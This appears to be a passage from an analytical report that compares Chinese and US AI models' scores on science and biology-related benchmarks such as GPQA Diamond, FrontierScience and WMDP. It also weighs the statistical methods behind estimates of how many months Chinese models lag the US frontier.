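Chinese models have only scattered scores on hazard tests, mostly from outside testers. The record is fuller for general science because developers in both countries routinely report scores on GPQA Diamond. The best Chinese models' scores on it rose from about 59% in December 2024 to about 92% in July 2026. Since May 2025, they have mostly been three to six percentage points behind the best US models. However, fewer than a tenth of the questions are about biology, and the leading models now answer nearly every question on the test correctly.

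### What GPQA Diamond contains

For GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), researchers from New York University asked specialists who had PhDs or were working towards them to write four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer the questions, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the people from other fields spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question and got only 34% right.

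*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists three nested sets: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. The Diamond set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong.

The usual expert baseline is 65%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives that figure for the 198 Diamond questions, but *Sanity Checks* gives it for the set of 448, and puts it at 74% with the mistakes that experts recognised afterwards left out. For Diamond itself, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, give 81.3%. That is the right comparison for a Diamond score, though it flatters the experts, since the team chose the questions partly because experts had got them right. (If both checkers had answered every Diamond question correctly, the baseline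 would be 100%, so the team must have let in some that one of them first missed.)

When Chinese models reached expert level depends on which expert baseline is used. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 72% in January 2025, above the 65% baseline but well below the 81.3% Diamond baseline. R1-0528, released that May, matched the Diamond baseline exactly, scoring 81.3% in CAISI's evaluation.

Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research also counted the questions in GPQA Diamond by subject and found 86 in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. A model could get every biology question wrong and still score 90.4%, the score CAISI recorded for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

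Developers rarely publish scores by subject, although it would take little work. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* is a ready-made version of the test that can run one subject alone, and it runs each question four times by default. Repeated runs wouldn't make a biology score precise, because the test has only 19 biology questions. Each is worth more than five points, and a score of 90% has a standard error of 6.9 points. A chemistry score would be more useful, since its standard error at 90% is 3.1 points.

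In early 2025, Balachandran and colleagues ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini scored between 76% and 78%, while R1 and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking scored 72% to 73%. All the reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in biology and chemistry. If R1 scored 72.5% overall and was exactly 25 points better in physics, it got about 87% of the physics questions right and 62% of the biology and chemistry questions. Its overall score was therefore about ten points higher than its biology and chemistry score, and the same was true of its US rivals.

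Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many physics problems break down into several simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry depend more on knowledge and subject-specific steps. The models wrote longer answers to the chemistry questions without getting more of them right.

The best scores of 2026 are too high for a 25-point split. GPT-5.5 got 189 of the 198 questions right in CAISI's test, so even if all nine mistakes were in biology and chemistry, it scored 92% in those subjects. V4 Pro made 19 mistakes, so its score in the same subjects could be as low as 83%. Based on the totals alone, GPT-5.5 could be as many as 17 points ahead of V4 Pro in biology and chemistry, or as many as 8 points behind. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall gap of five points is a poor guide to the gap in either subject.

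### The record since DeepSeek-V3

Developers' own figures come mainly from *GPQA Diamond*, a dated list of scores published by There's AI For That, and *DeepSeek V4 Benchmarks*, a third-party transcription of the tables in DeepSeek's V4 report. DeepSeek-V3's score comes from *Benchmark Rankings*, an aggregator whose figure for R1 is DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI, CAISI, Artificial Analysis and the testing company Vals AI ran models themselves.

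OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* adds scores for later models. OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many companies' models, tests those models on a fixed set of GPQA questions. Its figures for individual models come from unofficial copies of the leaderboard, such as *GPQA Diamond*, and are less trustworthy.

In the table, "developer" marks a score that a company reported itself. Each comparison uses a leading US model from about the same month, with a score from the same tester where possible. All scores are percentages.

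| Release | Chinese model | Score | US model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1, developer | o1 | 76–78, Balachandran and colleagues |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5, developer; 71.7, Epoch AI; 72.6, CAISI | o1 | 76–78, Balachandran and colleagues |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | 71.1, developer; 70.7, Epoch AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0, developer |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.3, CAISI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0, developer |
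| Aug 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.3, CAISI | GPT-5 | 86.9, CAISI |
| Sep 2025 | GLM-4.6 | 81.0, developer | Grok 4 | 87.5, developer |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8, CAISI | GPT-5 | 86.9, CAISI |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4, developer | Grok 4 | 87.5, developer |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5 397B | 85.4, OpenRouter copy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3, DeepSeek's V4 report |
| By Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 86.2, DeepSeek's V4 report | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3, DeepSeek's V4 report |
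| By Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 90.5, DeepSeek's V4 report | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3, DeepSeek's V4 report |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1, developer; 90.4, CAISI | GPT-5.5 | 95.5, CAISI |
| Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 91.4, CAISI | GPT-5.5 | 95.5, CAISI |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.9, OpenRouter copy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1, OpenRouter copy; 95.2, Vals AI |
| Aug 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 90.3, OpenRouter copy | GPT-5.6 Sol | as above |
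| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 85.4, OpenRouter copy | GPT-5.6 Sol | as above |
| Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.4, OpenRouter copy | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3, Artificial Analysis |

The gap in the December 2025 row is probably too small, because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro by then. Qwen3.7 Max, a later Alibaba model, scored 90.9% on OpenRouter.

DeepSeek's early GPQA scores were low. Epoch AI measured 42% for DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. V3 scored 59% that December, and R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 71.5%, mainly because it reasons before it answers. DeepSeek's own figures show the same effect within a single model, V4 Pro, which scored 72.9% with reasoning off, 89.1% at the high setting and 90.1% at the maximum. Without reasoning, V4 Pro is only about as good as R1 was with it. Turning reasoning on barely changed WMDP biology scores, so GPQA evidently depends more on reasoning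 and less on recall than WMDP biology does.

After R1-0528, DeepSeek's scores on this test changed little for the rest of 2025. They were 81.3%, 79.3% and 82.4%, and the differences between them could be due to chance. V4 then scored nearly eight points higher.

The OpenRouter rows are the hardest to compare with the others. On OpenRouter, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, but Vals AI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is three points higher. One likely reason is how long the model reasoned. In a second copy of *GPQA Diamond*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 3,600 tokens per question, K3 about 10,000, and the August version of V4 Pro about 37,000. Token use can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly 30,000 tokens per question and scored 86.5% on OpenRouter, compared with 91% in CAISI's test. Kimi K2.6 also scored about four points lower on OpenRouter than in DeepSeek's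 report.

The scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are poor evidence that either model is worse at science than its predecessor. GLM-5.3 scored 85.4%, below both GLM-5.2 (91.4%) and the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash (90.9%) on the same leaderboard. OpenRouter warns that a sudden drop in a model's score usually comes from a fault in how a provider runs the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score has no error margin, and the model used only about 2,000 tokens per question, a fifth as many as K3.

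The best models have little room left to improve on this test. Gemini 4 Argon led OpenRouter's table in November 2026 with 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's with 96.3%. The three best models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* were within 0.75 points of each other, or one and a half questions, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated" in May. OpenRouter now uses it mainly as a cheap check that a provider's copy of a model is working.

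### CAISI's results for science

CAISI gives the most useful comparisons because it runs Chinese and US models itself. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. In hacking and software engineering, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was fair for those two areas. The science results were much closer. CAISI republished them in December 2025 alongside its results for Kimi K2 Thinking. MMLU-Pro is the broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

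| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.3 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.8 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 87.5 |
| gpt-oss | 71.2 | 85.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was 3.1 points behind GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, which is less than one standard error of the difference. DeepSeek V3.1 was 7.6 points behind, or about two standard errors. Every Chinese model in the table except the original DeepSeek R1 beat Claude Opus 4, and all of them beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On MMLU-Pro, the top five models were within 1.2 points of each other, so that test no longer separated them.

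In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them in science. It ran the model on cloud hardware it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. To check its setup, it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test and got a matching result. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87% for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

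CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 followed much the same procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights and used a compressed version, which appears to be the one Z.ai serves to its own users. It again reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result, which suggests that compression did little to reduce the model's performance. To reduce refusals by the US models, CAISI turned off the filters that run alongside them, but the models could still refuse because of their training.

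The table combines the two evaluations. The margins are standard errors, which CAISI gave only in July.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
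| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 | 74 |

GPT-5.5 was very likely stronger than V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, where it answered ten more questions correctly. That lead is two standard errors if the two scores are independent, and more if the models share mistakes. If both models missed seven of the same questions, then GPT-5.5 alone was right on twelve and V4 Pro alone on two. The lead would then have a standard error of √14, or 3.7 questions, which makes it about 2.7 standard errors. Chance could explain almost any ordering of the other models, such as GLM-5.2 beating Claude Opus 4.8 by one question.

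The same gap in points also reflects a larger ratio of mistakes when both scores are near the top of the scale. In the 2025 results, R1-0528 made 1.4 times as many mistakes as GPT-5. V4 Pro made 2.1 times as many as GPT-5.5, although the gap in points was slightly smaller. If the answer key is wrong on a few questions that both models were marked as missing, the ratio of real mistakes is higher still. With five such questions, V4 Pro would have made fourteen real mistakes and GPT-5.5 four.

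CAISI has no matching science result for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking.

### FrontierScience

The best models have more room to improve on FrontierScience than on GPQA Diamond, and most FrontierScience questions require a model to write an answer instead of choosing one. OpenAI built the benchmark in two parts, one with problems in the style of the international science olympiads and one with open-ended problems like those a PhD researcher meets within a larger project. CAISI ran only the olympiad part for its GLM-5.2 assessment, and a language model marked the short answers. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro got the same scores in that assessment as in May, after rounding, so the May scores probably come from the olympiad part too. These scores are much better evidence of how well a model solves difficult set problems than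 of how well it does research.

V4 Pro scored 74% in the May evaluation, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, two points above Claude Opus 4.6 and five below GPT-5.5. Chance could explain each of these gaps. In July, the widest gap between a US and a Chinese model was 9.5 points (2.3 standard errors), between Mythos Preview and V4 Pro.

CAISI's margins of error may be too narrow. All five of its July scores are multiples of half a point, and both the scores and the margins are consistent with 200 marked answers. If those answers came from asking 100 questions twice, the standard errors would be about four points, and the gap between Mythos Preview and V4 Pro would be less than two standard errors.

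V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by about the same amount on FrontierScience, which has no answer options, as on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond. Removing the answer options seemed to widen the gap on laboratory protocols, where R1-0528 scored less than half as high as o4-mini on BioLP-Bench. However, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are a year newer than those models, and olympiad problems require quite different skills from finding a flaw in a written procedure.

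### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is even harder. Its 2,500 expert-vetted questions cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. DeepSeek's V4 report compares six models on it, with and without tools.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 40.0 | 53.1 |
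| Kimi K2.6 | 90.5 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1 | 37.7 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.2 | 34.7 | 50.4 |

Without tools, all three US models scored higher than all three Chinese ones. If DeepSeek used the full set of 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.7-point lead over V4 Pro is nearly five times the standard error of the difference. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about two points, which could be due to chance.

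With tools, the US models no longer take the top three places. Kimi K2.6 gained 17.6 points and came first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.2 and fell to fourth. V4 Pro came last. DeepSeek gave its models web search and Python for search tasks, and a model that searches well can look up facts it doesn't know. It could also find the exam questions, which have been public for some time, so the scores without tools are the better measure of what a model knows.

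The exam mixes the sciences with mathematics and the humanities, and a lead of several points could come entirely from one of those areas, so neither column measures biology or chemistry specifically. Reasoning also accounts for most of the score. V4 Pro scored 7.7% with reasoning off and 34.5% at the high setting.

The same report includes SimpleQA-Verified, a purer test of recall made up of short factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6% and V4 Pro 57.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about 46% and 45%, and GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored below 40%. The questions aren't specifically scientific, but the scores suggest that the Chinese models shouldn't be treated as a group. V4 Pro appears to hold far more facts than K2.6, although the two are half a point apart on GPQA Diamond.

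### Do public tests flatter Chinese models?

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, an older model, and about eight months behind the US frontier overall. Critics of self-reported scores suspect that a developer may publish scores that nobody else can reproduce, report only the tests on which its model does well, or train the model on the test questions, knowingly or not.

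There is little evidence that developers inflated their GPQA Diamond scores. CAISI reproduced the results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI had earlier compared developers' claims with its own runs for eight models, including R1 and Qwen3.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
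| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

No difference between a developer's score and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and the two Chinese developers' scores were the closest to Epoch AI's. However, Epoch AI's method could miss a real exaggeration of two points. Its standard errors of two to three points include chance variation in which questions a test contains, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so that variation mostly cancels out in the comparison. If any developers exaggerated slightly, the table gives more reason to suspect the American ones.

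Selective reporting is a better-founded worry, though not for science. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and V4 Pro did badly on several that are missing from DeepSeek's report. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's comparison table also omits FrontierScience, but V4 Pro did about as well against the US models on that test as on GPQA Diamond. The table includes science results that are unflattering to V4 Pro, which is fifth of six on GPQA Diamond, behind Kimi K2.6, and last on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It does not include GPT-5.5, which is newer than the US models DeepSeek chose.

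CAISI's matching result doesn't rule out contamination, because V4 Pro would have given any answers it had memorised in CAISI's test as well as in DeepSeek's. GPQA's questions have circulated since 2023, and OpenRouter cautions that no public benchmark can guarantee that its questions are absent from training data. US models could be contaminated too, so contamination would give the Chinese models an advantage in the comparison only if it raised their scores more.

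V4 Pro's poor results on the two non-public benchmarks could mean that it memorised answers to public tests, but they could also reflect the different skills those benchmarks test. V4 Pro did just as badly on CAISI's public capture-the-flag hacking test, with an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the pattern. A fairer check would be a non-public test in the same subject, and SecureBio's molecular biology test comes close. Kimi K3 scored within about a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on it, which would be hard to explain if Chinese models owed their science scores mainly to memorised answers. V4 Pro did less well, scoring at least four points below GPT-5.5.

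The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's findings on V4 Pro but warned that the agency probably has a political agenda, and Lutnick's remarks about American dominance did not dispel that impression. A biased tester could choose benchmarks that favor its own side or run a rival's model carelessly. On GPQA Diamond, however, CAISI's score for V4 Pro was 0.3 points higher than DeepSeek's own.

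## How many months behind the Chinese models were

A five-point lead can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast scores on the test are rising. Policymakers and journalists therefore often describe the gap as a lag, the time between a US model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Published estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2026 range from about three to eight months. None covers biology and chemistry alone, so the lag in those subjects has to be estimated from test scores.

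### Matching scores on one test

The simplest method looks for the earliest US model with an equal or higher score on the same test. If a Chinese model came out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest release date of any US model that scored S or more, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to open-weight and proprietary models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. That is the lag at GLM-5.2's own level. The best proprietary model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the rule can't show how long a Chinese developer will need to get there.

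The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* allow the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025. Most release dates here and below come from Epoch AI's model database.

| Test | R1-0528 | Earliest US model in the comparison to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off (86.3), 24 Feb 2025 | 3 months |
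| WMDP chemistry | 78.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.4), 20 May 2025 | 8 days |
| ProtocolQA | 76.9 | None | None |
| BioLP-Bench | 20.9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off (28.0), 24 Feb 2025 | 3 months |
| SeqQA | 49.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on (57.2), 24 Feb 2025 | 3 months |

DeepSeek's V3-0324 model, from March 2025, scored 77.2% on chemistry. No US model in the comparison reached that level until Gemini 2.5 Flash two months later.

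The three-month figure recurs because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the oldest strong US model that the laboratory tested. R1 was 1.4 points behind o4-mini on WMDP biology and 24 points behind it on BioLP-Bench, yet the lag is three months on both tests. The next older US model from a leading developer, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 14.9% on BioLP-Bench. US models therefore passed R1's 20.9% between November and February, but the laboratory tested no models released in between.

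*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes this as a general problem. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score. Comparing a Chinese model with the next higher-scoring US model understates the lag, while using the next lower-scoring one overstates it. For R1 on BioLP-Bench, these comparisons give lags of three and six months, respectively. A straight line between GPT-4o's score and the 30.3% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with reasoning on reaches R1's score of 20.9% in late December 2024, which gives a lag of about five months.

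The choice of US models can matter even more. The Shanghai comparison does not include OpenAI's o1, which came out on 17 December 2024. According to AI Frontiers, o1 scored about 87% on WMDP. If that score is comparable with R1's 86.3% in biology, the biology lag rises from three months to more than five.

Even five months may be too short, because the rule counts a difference in scores as real even when it could be due to chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, scored 85.1% on WMDP biology, which is 1.2 points below R1 and within one standard error of the difference. If the two models are equally knowledgeable, R1's lag is ten months. The same test has therefore given lags of three, five and ten months for R1. Testing R1 again would not settle which is right, because US scores rose too slowly over that period to show when US models reached 86%.

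### One ability level from many tests

CAISI uses a method that doesn't depend on any single pair of scores. It gives each model i one ability level θᵢ and each test question or task j one difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the simplest form of item response theory, the method Ellison and colleagues used for biology questions. In this form, the questions differ only in difficulty.

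The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points multiply the odds by three, so a lead of E points gives

ratio of odds = 3^(E / 200)

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the model at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points makes its odds of success on any given task about three times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points makes its odds about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3). The two scores are uncertain by about 28 points each way, so the ratio could be roughly 10 to 16. The Decoder describes CAISI's scale for hacking as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which is slightly steeper and would make the ratio 14.

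A twelvefold difference in the odds of success can mean a large or very small difference in the success rate. GPT-5.5's predicted success rate is 93% on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, and 99% on one that V4 Pro completes 90% of the time.

To estimate the gap in months, CAISI plotted the abilities of the best US and Chinese models by release date and fitted a straight line to each country's points. The US line reaches a given level of ability about eight months before the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they don't jump with each release. They also respond slowly if the pace changes, since one strong new model hardly moves a line fitted to a year or more of older ones.

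#### Which subjects produce the eight months

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and natural science is only one of them. The table compares two US models' odds of answering correctly with V4 Pro's on individual tests, using overall scores. It leaves out one mathematics test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5's odds relative to V4 Pro's | Opus 4.6's odds relative to V4 Pro's |
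|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Software | PortBench | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Natural science | GPQA Diamond | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Natural science | FrontierScience | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

All of these ratios are well below 12.5, partly because each test mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro had a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a test and a 1% chance of solving each of the rest, it would score about 45%. A model with 12.5 times its odds on every task would score about 55%, and the ratio of their overall odds would be only 1.5. The ratios are useful for comparing tests with each other, but they understate the difference in ability.

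Hacking, abstract reasoning and the private software test produce most of the gap. The large ratio on SMT 2025 (4.1) comes from scores of 99% and 96%, where one or two problems change the odds a lot. In science, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, which had come out less than three months earlier, so the matching rule gives a lag of about three months on CAISI's own science scores. That figure could be too low, because CAISI did not include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. If that model had already reached V4 Pro's science scores, the lag would be five months.

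Biology had almost no influence on CAISI's eight-month estimate. If the two science tests share their domain's weight equally, GPQA Diamond counts for a tenth of the total, and its 19 biology questions count for about 1%. FrontierScience adds some more biology questions, but a Chinese model could be far ahead or behind in biology without changing the estimate much.

### Four months or eight

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported a much shorter lag. It found that the best open-weight models since January, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI uses a different rule from CAISI's to convert the ability levels in its Epoch Capabilities Index into months.

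For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance with the bootstrap, as Meta did, recalculating the index after each redraw of its benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. It could therefore count as equal to a US model even if its best-estimate score was slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

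Under the 5% rule, having few test results for Chinese models would make their lag look shorter. A model with fewer results has an index that varies more between redraws, so it can more easily come out ahead of a better model in 5% of them.

The strict rule is also sensitive to small differences in a single model's score. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, had an index of 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. The strict rule therefore dates the crossing to GPT-5's release and gives a lag of eight months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the rule would have dated the crossing to a later US model, probably Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been less than five months.

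Epoch AI's result is close to CAISI's when measured in index points. The average gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading models gain 14 points a year, and at that pace it takes nearly seven months to gain eight points. Most of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates therefore comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

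Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's set includes the two non-public tests on which V4 Pro did badly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because developers of open-weight models plausibly tune them harder for public benchmarks and the leading US companies don't always release their strongest models.

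The two organisations also compare different groups. Some of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models aren't open-weight, and some open-weight models are American. Epoch AI compared Chinese models directly with US ones and found that the Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

#### The UK institute's figures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares open with closed models, using outside data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months for models released up to the autumn of 2025. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis index, and the eight-month figure comes from tests of how long a task a model can complete, mostly in software. The report suggests that the two figures may differ because developers behind the frontier tune more for well-known benchmarks, or because open models have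 more trouble with long tasks.

It ran the matching rule in the opposite direction, starting from each leading closed model and finding the first open model to equal it. This rule can't yet assign a lag to closed models that no open model has matched, although their lags will turn out to be the longest. An average over the matched models is therefore somewhat too low whenever recent US releases are still ahead.

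Neither figure is specific to biology or chemistry. UK AISI could probably calculate a figure for each subject, since it has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in each, on which PhD-level experts score only about 40% to 50%. Its report does not name the models behind its results, so outsiders can't tell which results belong to Chinese models.

UK AISI has published an estimate in months for hacking, but biology has no such estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early to mid-2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI's results support that warning, since V4 Pro was much further behind GPT-5.5 in hacking than in science.

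One estimate, from SaferAI, does include biology, but combines it with hacking. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web. Those two models came out about two months before GLM-5.2. If SaferAI meant that GLM-5.2 only matched US models a few months older than GPT-5.5, then GLM-5.2 was about two months further behind at release than "a few months" suggests.

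### Did the lag shrink?

The scores give no good evidence that the Chinese models' lag in biology, chemistry or general science shrank between early 2025 and late 2026. Only GPQA Diamond has enough dated scores to track the lag over that whole period. The table shows the result of applying the matching rule to the scores in the section on graduate-level science.

| Chinese model and release | Score | Earliest US model on record to score as high | Lag |
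|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 71.5–72.6 | o1, Dec 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 81.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | 83.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 Dec 2025 | 82.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 Apr 2026 | 90.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 3 months |
| GLM-5.2, 16 Jun 2026 | 91.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 4 months |
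| Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | 91.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version, 13 Aug 2026 | 90.3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 Oct 2026 | 90.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 9 months |

The lag grew during 2025, fell sharply with V4 Pro and then grew again, but most of this pattern is uncertain. Kimi K2 Thinking's lag is seven months only because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2 points higher, and the two scores come from different testers. If only CAISI's scores are used, Kimi's match is GPT-5 and its lag is three months. The 2026 lags could be up to three months longer than the table shows, because the record has no score for Gemini 3 Pro. R1's lag would be four months instead of one if the preview version of o1, from September 2024, had already scored as high as R1.

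*How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which supports the short lag in January 2025. The newsletter Interconnects plausibly attributes this to DeepSeek moving to reasoning models very quickly and releasing one before many American companies did. If so, the one-month lag would reflect how quickly DeepSeek copied one new technique, and the lag would grow again as US developers improved on it.

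The hazard tests have too few dates to show a trend over 2025 and 2026:

- **WMDP.** Scores exist for models of 2023 and 2025 but not for Chinese models of 2026. Yi-34B, from November 2023, came nearly eight months after GPT-4, the only US model in Li and colleagues' comparison known to have beaten it. R1-0528's lag in biology was three to five months, or ten if the Llama model was its equal. In chemistry it fell from eight months to about a week.
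- **BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA.** The Chinese scores all come from mid-2025.
- **VCT.** R1's 38.6% came before any listed US model had scored as high, and the best Chinese score of 2026 is above every US score. Both results would mean no lag, but the Chinese models answered only text questions, and the US models answered the full test.

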